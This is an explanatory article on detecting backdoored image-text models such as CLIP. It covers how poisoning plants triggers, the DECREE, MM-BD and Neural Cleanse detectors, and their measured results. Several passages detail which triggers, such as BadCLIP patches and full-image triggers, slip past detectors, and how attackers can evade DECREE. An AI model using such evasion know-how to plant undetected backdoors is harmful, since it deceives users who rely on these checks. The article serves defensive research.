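# Detecting backdoored image-text models: DECREE, MM-BD, SEER and how their success is measured

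## Image-text models, backdoors and what a detector has to work with

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. An image-text model with a backdoor labels ordinary photographs about as well as one without. When a photograph contains the trigger, the model identifies it as the target, which is a class, text or image the attacker chose beforehand. People who use image-text models tend to download them ready-made, so the practical question is whether they can detect a backdoor with only the finished model. Model-level detection tries to determine whether the model as a whole has a backdoor, while other defences flag single inputs or training examples.

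DECREE, MM-BD and SEER are three such detectors. Researchers rank them by the share of backdoored models they flag, and by how far apart they score backdoored and clean models. Much of this work stems from a suspicion that the detectors do well on crude triggers, such as a white square in the corner of a photograph, and badly on triggers designed with the target's meaning in mind.

### How CLIP matches images to texts

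The best-known image-text model is CLIP, from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Both encoders use the same space, so an image and a text can be compared directly. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which runs from -1 to 1 and is high when two arrows point in nearly the same direction.

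The encoders learn together, a batch at a time. A batch of N pairs allows N × N ways of putting an image with a text, of which N are right and N² − N are wrong. Training raises the cosine similarity of the right pairs and lowers that of the wrong ones, which is why the method goes by the name of contrastive learning. If s_ij is the similarity between image i and text j, training minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \sum_{j}\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{i}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}\right]$$

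The first sum lowers the loss when each image is more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, and the second does the same for each text and its own image. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong texts as well as its own. The images did not need class labels.

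Classification comes almost free. The user writes down some classes, puts each into a phrase such as "a photo of a cat", and runs the phrases through the text encoder. The image goes through the image encoder, and the class whose phrase has the most similar embedding wins. This is zero-shot classification, so called because the model has seen no labelled examples of the task. Take a photograph of a cat and three captions, with invented similarities:

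| Caption | Clean photograph | Same photograph with a trigger, in a backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a cat | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| a photo of a dog | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| a photo of a truck | 0.19 | 0.31 |

CLIP multiplies the similarities by 1/τ, which OpenAI capped at 100. At that cap, the clean photograph gets logits, or raw class scores, of 27, 25 and 19. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 88%, 12% and under 0.1%, so small gaps between cosines become large gaps between probabilities. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching ResNet-50, a classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

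CLIP has no built-in list of classes. Users supply their own, or none if they use only the image encoder to search pictures or feed a small classifier of their own. This flexibility is a large part of CLIP's appeal, but it also makes CLIP awkward to scan for backdoors.

### How a backdoor gets in, and why accuracy does not reveal it

In the right-hand column of the table, the photograph's embedding has moved near "truck", while the captions are the same as before and their embeddings need not have moved. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, a 2026 survey, says more generally that a backdoor in a contrastive model changes the geometry of the embeddings as well as the boundaries between classes. The change can be large. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) found that two natural images typically had a similarity of about 0.1 in their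 CLIP models, whereas two images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78, whatever else was in them. A detector might be able to detect a backdoor by looking for unrelated images whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data. Developers scrape so many image-text pairs from the web that no human reviews them, and an attacker can slip in pairs that tie a trigger to the target. With 300 bad pairs among 3 million, or 0.01%, Carlini and Terzis reached an attack success rate of 50%, meaning that the model mistook half of the triggered images for the target. An attacker can also tamper with an encoder directly and publish it for download. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), who introduced DECREE in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, point out that a classifier trained on top of such an encoder can inherit the backdoor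 even when the classifier's own training data is clean.

Measuring a model's accuracy before using it does not reveal a backdoor. None of the models that Carlini and Terzis poisoned had a statistically significant loss of zero-shot accuracy. In *SEER*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues give figures for five pairs of clean and backdoored CLIP models. The backdoored model scored between 2.6 percentage points lower and 1.2 points higher than its clean counterpart, and it scored higher in two of the five pairs. The same five backdoored models assigned triggered images to the target at least 96% of the time. The accuracy losses are small partly because the team built its models to lose no more than 5%, but a real attacker has every reason to do the same. A real user also could not spot a drop of two points without a clean counterpart to compare with.

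A more basic reason is that a test set only shows how a model behaves on inputs like those in it. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues give the example of a face recogniser that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a certain symbol is in the picture. Testing it on thousands of faces without the symbol would not reveal the backdoor. In their slides, Wang and colleagues note that people tend to trust a network that passes its tests, and ask about the samples nobody tested.

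### What the triggers look like

A handful of attacks recur in tests of detectors, and each has a recognisable trigger.

| Attack | Appearance of the trigger |
|---|---|
| BadNets | a small opaque patch, often a white square in a corner |
| Blended | a faint second picture laid over the image |
| WaNet | a slight, smooth warp of the whole image |
| SIG | faint regular stripes, from a sine wave across the image |
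| SSBA | an invisible pattern, different for every image |
| BadEncoder | a square patch, with the backdoor in the image encoder itself |
| BadCLIP | a patch whose embedding lies close to the target's text |
| BadCLIP++ | a small patch like a QR code, also fitted to the target |

An attack's name refers to a technique more than to a particular trigger image. For Blended, Zhu and colleagues spread a faint Hello Kitty over the entire image, and *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) does the same. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) instead uses the white BadNets patch at a fifth of its strength. Two papers that report a detector's result "on Blended" may therefore have tested it on quite different triggers.

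*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) divides triggers into visible ones, such as BadNets, and invisible ones, such as WaNet, while Feng and colleagues separate patch-like triggers from pervasive ones, which affect the whole image. The second division probably matters more for detection. Whether a person would notice the pattern makes no difference to an algorithm, but an algorithm that looks for a small patch has little to find when the trigger is a warp. SSBA is an odd case under either scheme. As *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes it, the pattern is tailored to each image, so there is no single trigger to recover.

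BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SIG share a feature that is easy to overlook: the pattern has no connection with the target. A white square is no more like a truck than like a banana, and only the poisoned training ties the two together. Papers often call such patterns traditional triggers; "fixed visual triggers" describes them better. BadCLIP is different. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, fit the patch so that its embedding already lies near the text of the target, and they expect the backdoor to leave a fainter mark on the encoder as a result. (An unrelated attack has the same name, the one that Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, presented at the same conference.)

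Triggers of this kind are semantic triggers, but the phrase has another established meaning. In *Versatile Backdoor Attack*, a semantic trigger is a visible object in the scene that a person could name. Sunglasses would qualify even if the target were something unrelated, such as "truck". A BadCLIP patch could look like coloured static to a person and still be semantic in the embedding sense, meaning that its embedding is fitted to the target. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) combines elements of both. Its trigger was made to look like a QR code because such codes are common on posters and packaging, and its embedding was also fitted to the target. From here on, "semantic trigger" means one fitted to the target's meaning, because that property might make a backdoor harder to detect.

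### What the defender has

*BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) groups defences for CLIP by when they act. A developer can train in a way that resists poisoned data, or fine-tune a suspect model to try to remove the backdoor. A user can examine the model before deploying it, or screen each image as it arrives. Fine-tuning a model without examining it is risky because the backdoor may survive. When Zhu and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to their five backdoored models, the attack success rate stayed above 85% in every one, though methods designed for CLIP can do better.

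In the set-up of Zhu and colleagues, the person examining the model has downloaded it from an online repository or a commercial platform. She has no training data, only a limited number of clean, unlabelled images, which are easy to obtain. She does not know the target, which could be any word. Feng and colleagues assume much the same. They also aim to catch only attacks whose trigger is the same on every image and works on images of every class other than the target, which excludes SSBA.

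The defender does at least have the model's weights. With them she can compute how a small change in any pixel would shift an embedding, and so search for a trigger by optimisation instead of guessing. Someone who can reach a model only through a company's interface usually cannot do this, which Niu and colleagues give as one reason for screening images when the model is used.

### Neural Cleanse and the missing list of classes

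Most detectors of this kind are based on Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for ordinary image classifiers. It assumes that a backdoor reduces how much pictures must be changed to get the attacker's target label. Making a clean classifier call every picture a truck requires large changes to the pictures. If the classifier has a backdoor with "truck" as its target, a small patch is enough, because the attacker trained it to respond to one.

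The method tries every class in turn as the possible target. For each it searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel and controls how strongly the pattern covers the image x:

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot \Delta$$

The search looks for the smallest mask that still sends images of all other classes to the class on trial. This is trigger inversion: the defender works back from the model's behaviour to a pattern that would cause it. The result is one reconstructed trigger per class, and the remaining step is to ask whether one of them is suspiciously small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out the arithmetic. Take the size of each trigger (its L1 norm, a sum of absolute values), find the median size, and find the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that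 median. Then

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|\text{smallest size} - \text{median size}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

and an index above 2 marks the model as backdoored. Suppose a classifier has seven classes and the trigger sizes come out as 20, 90, 95, 100, 104, 110 and 115. The median is 100, the MAD is 10, and the index is 80 / 14.8, or about 5.4. The class with the trigger of size 20 is the likely target.

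*Towards A Critical Evaluation* equates an index above 2 with a better than 95% chance of a backdoor, which overstates the evidence. The 95% comes from the normal distribution, where about that share of values lies within two standard deviations of the middle, and the factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable with a standard deviation. But the index is always calculated for the smallest trigger. If the trigger sizes in a clean model with ten classes followed a normal curve, the smallest would fall more than two standard deviations below the middle about one time in five. Real trigger sizes need not follow that curve, so the threshold of 2 is best treated as a working convention and rechecked for each new kind of model.

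Neural Cleanse tries every class in turn, which is a problem for image-text models such as CLIP because they have no classes. The nearest substitute is to try every word in a dictionary. Zhu and colleagues say Neural Cleanse takes over 10 hours for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and they estimate about 20 days for a dictionary of 50,000 words. That search would still cover only single words, whereas a target can be a phrase or, as Feng and colleagues note, an image with no text attached.

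A defender could instead build an ordinary classifier on top of the encoder and scan that. Feng and colleagues tried this with an encoder whose backdoor target was an image of the digit one from a house-number dataset. When the classifier was trained to read house numbers, Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 2.18, just above the detection threshold. On the same encoder, the index was 1.23 for a classifier of everyday objects and 1.49 for one of traffic signs, so Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor. The scan worked only when the defender happened to choose a task that included the attacker's target. It also can't be applied to zero-shot use, where there is no classifier to scan.

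Later detectors get around the missing list in different ways. DECREE ignores the target and searches for a small patch that makes the encoder produce similar embeddings for all images. SEER searches for the target word and the trigger together. Both are still forms of trigger inversion. MM-BD instead uses model inspection, which judges a model by some property of its outputs or weights without reconstructing a trigger. It looks for an unusually large score margin for one class.

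Another way to inspect a model is to train a second model to tell clean models from backdoored ones, but for encoders this takes too long to be practical. Feng and colleagues cite a method of this type that needs 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models, and they say that making one backdoored encoder takes 48 hours. Making 2,048 of them one after another would take about eleven years.

Inversion produces a candidate trigger, which the defender can test by stamping it on new photographs and seeing where the model maps them. However, the defender must assume in advance what form the trigger takes, and the usual assumption, a compact patch, suits BadNets far better than WaNet. Inspection requires no assumption about the trigger's appearance, but it works only if the backdoor disturbs the property the detector measures. When it flags a model, it gives the defender a score but no trigger to test.

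## DECREE: searching for a small patch that makes all images look alike

A backdoored image encoder leaves a trace that anyone with the trigger can easily measure. Feng and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They did this for a clean encoder and a backdoored one, first on the original pictures and then with the attacker's trigger added to each.

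| Encoder | Pictures without the trigger | Pictures with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
| Backdoored | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

A mixed set of pictures normally has a low average similarity. These encoders place images of the same sort close together and images of different sorts far apart, and Carlini and Terzis found that the similarity of two embeddings predicts how likely the two images are to share a label. On the clean encoder, the trigger makes the pictures slightly more alike, as expected when they all gain the same mark, but the classes stay separate. On the backdoored encoder, the trigger removes almost all differences between the pictures' embeddings, which fall in one small region that Feng and colleagues call the dense area. The attacker's target lies in this region. The similarity of 0.78 that Carlini and Terzis measured between triggered images in CLIP is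 a milder case of the same effect.

Without the trigger, the two encoders look much the same (0.2193 against 0.2442), and the defender does not have the trigger. DECREE therefore searches for the smallest pattern that makes the encoder produce similar embeddings for all images, and judges the encoder by the size of that pattern.

If the same pattern covers every picture completely, the embeddings are identical on any encoder. Clean and backdoored encoders differ in how much of the picture the pattern has to cover to make the embeddings similar. In a backdoored encoder, the dense area lies close to the embeddings of ordinary pictures, so a small patch should be enough to push them into it. A clean encoder has no such area, so the pattern has to cover much more of the picture.

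### The search

The defender starts with some ordinary images, which need no labels, and a random pattern t and mask, which work as in Neural Cleanse.

The published notation needs one repair. In the equations of Feng and colleagues, the mask m is the share of each pixel that stays, yet the search minimises the size of m. Read literally, that would reward the largest possible trigger. Their explanations and results leave no doubt that they minimise the share that the pattern replaces. If a = 1 − m stands for that share, an image x with the pattern on it becomes

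$$x' = (1-a)\cdot x + a\cdot t$$

The search stamps the same pattern on a batch of N images, runs them through the encoder E, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$s(a,t) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),\,E(x'_q)\big)$$

(The sum also pairs each image with itself, which always gives 1. With batches of 128 images, this raises the average by less than 0.01.) The loss function is −s, so lowering the loss makes the images more alike. The whole problem is then

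$$\min_{a,\,t}\ \|a\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(a,t) > 0.99$$

where ‖a‖₁ adds up the values of a over the image. The search uses the encoder's weights to adjust all the values of a and t a little at each step. The pattern has to bring the embeddings together, and it has to do so with as little coverage as possible.

These formulas contain no target. DECREE only requires the encoder to map the patched images to the same place, wherever that is, so it needs one search per encoder, while Neural Cleanse needs one per class. This makes DECREE faster: it took 15 to 20 seconds on CIFAR-10 encoders, while Neural Cleanse took roughly five to ten minutes on the same encoders and missed one backdoor. Before it could run, Neural Cleanse also needed a classifier to scan, which took more than an hour to train.

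### What the score measures

The sum ‖a‖₁ grows with the resolution of the image, so Feng and colleagues divide it by the largest sum that any input to the encoder can have:

$$PL^1 = \frac{\|a\|_1}{\|\hat{x}\|_1}$$

Here x̂ is that largest input, an all-white image. If a counts once for each colour channel, PL¹ is the average of a over the image. It is 0 when there is no pattern and 1 when the pattern hides the whole image. DECREE classifies an encoder as backdoored if PL¹ is below 0.1.

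In a 224 × 224-pixel image, the usual size for CLIP, an opaque 16 × 16-pixel patch has a = 1 on 256 of the 50,176 pixels and a = 0 on the rest, so its PL¹ is about 0.005. An overlay with 20% opacity has a = 0.2 on every pixel, so its PL¹ is 0.2. That is about forty times larger than the solid patch's PL¹, and too large to be flagged under DECREE's threshold.

The sizes of the planted triggers, 0.005 for the patch and 0.2 for the overlay, don't by themselves determine whether DECREE detects them, because DECREE scores the pattern that its own search finds. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, ran DECREE on CLIP models with both triggers. On one model with the patch, the recovered pattern scored 0.021, about four times the size of the real patch. On the corresponding model with the overlay, it scored 0.044, less than a quarter of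 the size of the real overlay. If the real patch pushed the similarity above 0.99, a perfect search would never return anything larger than that patch. So either the search sometimes stops before it reaches the smallest solution, or it requires more similarity than the real trigger produces.

Feng and colleagues saw the same loose connection when they varied the trigger on CIFAR-10 encoders. Squares covering between 2.4% and 19.1% of the picture gave scores between 0.012 and 0.049. Feng and colleagues suggest that an encoder learns only part of a large trigger. The square's position hardly mattered, but its colour did. A white square scored 0.037, a green one of the same size 0.082 and a purple one 0.081. DECREE detected all of these backdoors, though the scores for the green and purple squares were fairly close to the threshold.

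The recovered pattern can still hint at where the trigger is. It tended to drift towards the lower right corner on encoders with a white square planted there, but spread evenly over the picture on clean encoders.

### One threshold for all encoders

Neural Cleanse gets its baseline by comparing a model's classes with one another, but DECREE produces only one number per encoder and needs an outside baseline. Feng and colleagues defend their threshold of 0.1 on the grounds that all the square triggers they tried scored below it, and that a trigger covering more than a fifth of the picture would be too conspicuous to be useful. This argument is reasonable for opaque patches but doesn't apply to faint overlays, which can cover the whole picture without drawing attention.

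The scores of clean encoders matter just as much, and they vary widely. The clean examples that Feng and colleagues illustrate score between 0.111 and 0.191. Abdelraheem and colleagues measured 0.147 on a clean ViT-B/32 CLIP model and 0.301 on the larger ViT-L/14. Both models use a transformer as the image encoder instead of the older ResNet design. A threshold of 0.1 is therefore just below the scores of some clean encoders and far below those of others. A ViT-L/14 that scored 0.15 would pass as clean, although its score is about half that of the clean ViT-L/14 above.

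Abdelraheem and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each suspect encoder with a clean one of the same architecture. This rule is better whenever the defender can get such an encoder and has reason to trust it. OpenAI's releases are an obvious reference for the well-known CLIP architectures, but if a company trains an unusual architecture and publishes only one encoder, the defender has no clean encoder to compare it with.

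The number and source of the images used in the search matter little. On one group of CIFAR-10 encoders, the score was 0.037 with 1,000 images, 0.035 with 100 and 0.034 with 50. Feng and colleagues also used images from a different dataset, STL-10, to scan encoders trained on CIFAR-10, and the clean and backdoored encoders still separated clearly.

### The test on 444 encoders

The main experiment covered 444 encoders, 111 clean and 333 backdoored. DECREE flagged 330 of the backdoored encoders (a detection success rate of 99.1%) and 2 of the clean ones (a false positive rate of 1.8%).

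| Encoders | Attacker's target | Backdoored encoders flagged | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three sizes of ResNet | an image | 225 of 225 | 2 of 75 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | an image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | an image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | a text | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

Feng and colleagues also measured how well the scores separate the two groups across all thresholds. The area under the ROC curve was 0.998, which means a randomly chosen backdoored encoder has a smaller score than a randomly chosen clean one about 99.8% of the time.

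These results are excellent, but the test was fairly easy. Two-thirds of the backdoored encoders handled images of only 32 × 32 pixels. The standard trigger, a white square in the lower right corner, is about the easiest kind to find when searching for a small patch. It measured 10 × 10 pixels on the small images and 24 × 24 on the large ones.

Feng and colleagues also kept only backdoors that worked well. When the target was an image, the attack had to succeed at least 99% of the time in a classifier built on the encoder. When the target was a text, they used Carlini and Terzis's z-score, which measures how many standard deviations more similar triggered images are to each other than ordinary images are. They counted an encoder as backdoored if its z-score was above 2.5. They re-created this attack themselves because Carlini and Terzis had not released their code.

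This selection rule favours DECREE, because the z-score measures almost the same thing that DECREE searches for. An encoder whose triggered images cluster only weakly would have been excluded before the test. So 33 out of 36 is the detection rate for text-target backdoors that already show this clustering, and the rate for all text-target backdoors may be lower.

### Image targets and text targets in CLIP

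Only the CLIP rows of the table apply to image-text models. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so Feng and colleagues downloaded a CLIP encoder and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. The defender in these tests also had none of the original training images.

In half of the backdoored CLIP encoders, the target was a picture of a "priority road" sign, a house number one or a truck. DECREE found all 36 of these encoders. In the other half, the target was the word "priority", "one" or "truck", set into 18 caption templates such as "a blurry photo of a truck". DECREE found every encoder with "priority" or "truck" as its target, and 9 of the 12 with "one".

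Feng and colleagues attribute the misses to the use of text targets. An image target has one embedding, and a backdoor can pull all triggered images towards it. A target word appears in many captions with slightly different embeddings, so the triggered images cluster less tightly and it is harder for a small patch to push their similarity above 0.99. This may well explain why backdoors with text targets are harder to detect than those with image targets, but it doesn't explain why all three misses had the same target word, since "priority" and "truck" were put into the same templates. With 12 encoders per word, the difference could also be chance.

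Feng and colleagues note that a slightly higher threshold would also have caught the missed encoders, and their ROC area for the CLIP encoders alone is 1.000. But they could pick that threshold only after seeing which encoders had backdoors. A defender with one downloaded model would have to choose it in advance, and a higher threshold is more likely to flag clean encoders by mistake in architectures whose clean scores are not far above 0.1.

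The absence of false alarms on CLIP is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only 24 clean CLIP encoders were tested. Even if they were independent, a true false positive rate of around 10% could still produce no false alarms in 24 tries, and encoders that descend from the same OpenAI release are probably not independent.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

Feng and colleagues warn that DECREE may fail on stealthy attacks and on triggers that spread over the whole image. They tested DECREE on three more attacks against encoders. It detected CorruptEncoder, which uses a patch, with a PL¹ of about 0.08, but missed SSLBackdoor and CTRL, which both scored about 0.23. Missing SSLBackdoor is less worrying, because the attack itself worked less than 10% of the time. CTRL's trigger covers the whole image, and Feng and colleagues consider the attack outside DECREE's intended scope.

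That restriction seemed minor in 2023. Feng and colleagues had tried to plant two other kinds of trigger in an encoder, the warp of WaNet and the image-specific pattern of SSBA. The attacks succeeded 10.23% and 10.02% of the time, about the 10% expected from guessing among the classifier's ten classes. The same procedure with a patch succeeded 99.73% of the time. They concluded that such triggers hardly work on encoders, because training without labels gives the encoder no clear class to tie a subtle pattern to.

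This conclusion has not held up on CLIP. Abdelraheem and colleagues worked with models whose backdoors targeted the word "banana". In the ViT-B/32 model, the warp succeeded 93% of the time and the 20% overlay 99.7% of the time. In the ViT-L/14 model, both succeeded more than 99% of the time. A likely reason is that CLIP learns from captions, which can serve as the labels that were missing in the earlier experiment, where the encoder was trained on pictures alone.

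DECREE nevertheless gave all of these models lower scores than the clean ones:

| CLIP model | PL¹, ViT-B/32 | PL¹, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.147 | 0.301 |
| 16 × 16 patch | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| 20% overlay | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| Warp | 0.092 | 0.044 |

All six backdoored models fall below 0.1, although the ViT-B/32 with the warp only just does. A warp moves pixels instead of replacing them, so no combination of mask and pattern can reproduce it. DECREE must have found a different patch that also moves embeddings into a region where they cluster. The method therefore depends less on the shape of the trigger than its design suggests. However, the evidence is thin, with one score per trigger and architecture, and CTRL remains a clear counterexample.

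Abdelraheem and colleagues used the patterns recovered by DECREE to try to remove backdoors from CLIP without knowing the trigger, and their results suggest that the patterns are connected to the backdoors. They stamped the pattern on clean images and guessed the target from which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes the model chose. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on images with the pattern, paired with captions for that class, to find which weight changes strengthen the backdoor. Subtracting those changes from the original weights should weaken it.

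On ViT-B/32, this reduced the success rate of the real triggers from between 84% and 99.7% to below 1% for the patch, the overlay and the warp. A pattern unrelated to the backdoor would be unlikely to achieve that. The repair lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 to 5.8 percentage points. On ViT-L/14, the real patch trigger still succeeded 15% of the time after the repair. A defender who only wants to know whether a model is backdoored can skip the repair and check how the model classifies unrelated photographs with the recovered pattern applied. DECREE does not name the target, but if the pattern makes the model classify these photographs as "banana", that is a strong reason to distrust the model. This check takes only minutes.

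DECREE can miss a trigger even when it is a patch. BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ both use a patch as a semantic trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues left BadCLIP out of this part of their study because earlier work had reported that DECREE fails to detect it, and DECREE flagged only 10% of the models with BadCLIP++ in the 2026 test by Liang and colleagues. An attacker can also try to evade DECREE deliberately, but when Feng and colleagues tested this on a small CIFAR-10 encoder, evasion cut the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 69.9%.

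### Backdoors that the image encoder does not show

DECREE examines only the image encoder, but whether a backdoor takes effect also depends on how people use the encoder. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work in zero-shot classification but fail in a classifier trained on the same model's embeddings. The backdoor in a flagged encoder could therefore have no effect in a particular product, though few users would want to rely on that.

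The opposite case is more serious because a model can have a backdoor even when its image encoder is clean. The trigger might be a word or phrase in the text input. Feng and colleagues leave out text triggers because words are discrete. A search can make a pixel slightly brighter and test whether that helps, but there is nothing halfway between two words. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) introduced a detector, AMDET, that avoids this problem by searching among the numerical representations of words.

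A backdoor can also sit outside both encoders. Some companies pay a provider to adapt CLIP to their own classes by prompt tuning, which trains a small additional network to adjust the captions and leaves the encoders unchanged. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious provider can put the backdoor in that small network, where a detector that examines only the encoders cannot find it.

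## MM-BD: looking for a class with an unusually large score margin

The "MM" in MM-BD stands for maximum margin, not multimodal, although Liang and colleagues call the method "Multi-Modal Boundary Detection" in their 2026 test. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), a different team from the Wang and colleagues who wrote *Neural Cleanse*, designed it for ordinary classifiers, which have a fixed list of classes. *MM-BD* tested the method on images, speech and 3D point clouds, but not on an image-text model. Most of the evidence about its accuracy therefore comes from ordinary classifiers and doesn't establish how accurate it is on CLIP.

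A class's margin on an input is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. If a classifier gives a photograph logits of 12 for "truck", 7 for "car" and 3 for "cat", the margin of "truck" is 5. For each class, MM-BD searches for the largest margin that any input can produce, and flags the model if one class's largest margin is far above the rest. The defender needs no photographs and does not have to guess what the trigger looks like.

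### Why a trigger should widen the margin

Wang and colleagues expect a large margin because they think the classifier overfits to the trigger. The birds in a training set differ in species, pose, distance and lighting, so no single pattern of pixels identifies a bird. A trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, and the classifier has to learn to give the attacker's answer whatever else is in the picture. They argue that overfitting to this repeated pattern makes the target's logit abnormally high and lowers the logits of the other classes, both of which widen the target's margin.

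They illustrate the second effect with two CIFAR-10 classifiers. One was clean, and the other had a backdoor that used a single altered pixel as the trigger and "deer" as the target class. They searched each classifier for the input with the highest "deer" logit. The logits of the other classes were much lower in the backdoored classifier, even though the search maximized only the "deer" logit.

Wang and colleagues also give an argument for a linear classifier, in which the logit of class c is w_c · x. Suppose that after training, the correct class wins by a margin of at least τ on every training image. Let x be a photograph of a cat (the source class s), and let v be a trigger that the attacker adds to it to make the model answer "truck" (the target t). The clean photograph has to win as a cat, and the triggered one has to win as a truck:

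$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot x \ge \tau, \qquad (w_t - w_s)\cdot (x+v) \ge \tau$$

Adding the two inequalities removes x:

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \ge 2\tau$$

The trigger has to cancel the cat's lead of τ and then give the truck a lead of τ. If τ is 5, the trigger must change the difference between the two scores by at least 10, while an ordinary photograph of a truck only needs a lead of 5.

This argument does not prove that the target class will stand out. It compares two minimum values, and a clean class could still have a margin far above τ. It also applies only to the classes that the attacker poisoned. If the trigger works only on cats, the target's score has to exceed the "cat" score by 2τ, but its lead over "dog" or "car" has no guaranteed minimum. MM-BD measures a class's lead over its highest-scoring rival, so a backdoor with a single source class could easily produce a smaller margin.

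### From margins to a verdict

If g_c(x) is the logit of class c on input x, the maximum margin statistic is

$$r_c = \max_{x}\Big[g_c(x) - \max_{k\neq c} g_k(x)\Big]$$

Here x ranges over all possible images, including ones that look like noise. Nobody can check them all, so Wang and colleagues estimate r_c by gradient ascent. They start from an image of random pixels and adjust it in small steps until the margin stops growing. This search can get stuck on a local peak, so they run it from 30 random starts and keep the largest result, which may still be below the true maximum.

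A simpler method would maximise the logit alone and then measure the margin. Wang and colleagues tried this on a clean classifier for TinyImageNet, a dataset of 200 kinds of object. The input that maximised the "plunger" logit also produced a high "drumstick" logit, presumably because the two objects look alike, so the margin was small. Many classes have a lookalike, so the few without one have larger margins and look like outliers even in a clean model. Maximising the margin directly favours features that distinguish a plunger from a drumstick, and most classes then reach a reasonably large margin.

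A model with K classes has K statistics. MM-BD sets aside the largest, r_max, and fits a Gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive quantities) to the others. This curve describes how large the margins of ordinary classes tend to be. If H₀(r_max) is the share of the curve that lies below r_max, then

$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

Here p is the probability that at least one of K − 1 ordinary classes would have a margin as large as r_max. MM-BD flags the model if p is below 0.05 and identifies the class with the largest margin as the target.

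The number of classes strongly affects the verdict. Suppose r_max is larger than 99.9% of the fitted curve, so H₀ is 0.999. With 10 classes, p is 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.009, and MM-BD flags the model. With 1,000 classes, p is 1 − 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.63, and the model passes. This is reasonable, because a thousand ordinary classes will usually include a value or two that extreme. But a model with 1,000 classes is flagged only if r_max is above about 99.995% of the curve. The other 999 margins provide very little evidence about the curve's shape that far out, so the verdict depends heavily on the choice of a Gamma distribution.

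The formula corrects for the number of classes, unlike the fixed threshold of 2 in Neural Cleanse. However, it probably makes p slightly too small, because MM-BD leaves the largest margin out of the fit even when the model is clean, so the fitted curve is narrower than the real spread of clean margins. With 10 classes, the fit also uses only nine values, and Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarm rate above the intended 5% to having so few values.

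### Results on ordinary classifiers

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, with 30 clean classifiers and 30 backdoored ones for each of ten attack settings. The settings combined five triggers with two kinds of backdoor, one that works on images from a single source class and one that works on images from every class except the target. A detection counted only if the detector also identified the right target class. The table gives MM-BD's results next to those of Neural Cleanse and ABS, which looks for individual neurons that a backdoor has compromised. In each pair of percentages, the first is for a single source class and the second is for every class except the target.

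| Trigger | MM-BD | Neural Cleanse | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean models passed) | 86.7% | 56.7% | 93.3% |
| Faint chessboard over the image | 86.7 / 90.0% | 66.7 / 100% | 26.7 / 66.7% |
| One altered pixel | 83.3 / 100% | 56.7 / 36.7% | 66.7 / 80.0% |
| Patch of random noise | 90.0 / 100% | 93.3 / 96.7% | 46.7 / 96.7% |
| Patch of one colour | 76.7 / 100% | 90.0 / 76.7% | 73.3 / 46.7% |
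| Faint patch of noise | 86.7 / 100% | 36.7 / 33.3% | 80.0 / 90.0% |

MM-BD found 76.7% to 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the setting. Neural Cleanse did slightly better on solid patches with a single source class, but badly on the faint patch and the single pixel. ABS raised fewer false alarms than MM-BD but missed most of the chessboard backdoors with one source class. Making no assumption about the trigger's shape seems to help MM-BD. In a separate test, it found all ten models with the WaNet warp and eight of ten with a trigger that differs from image to image.

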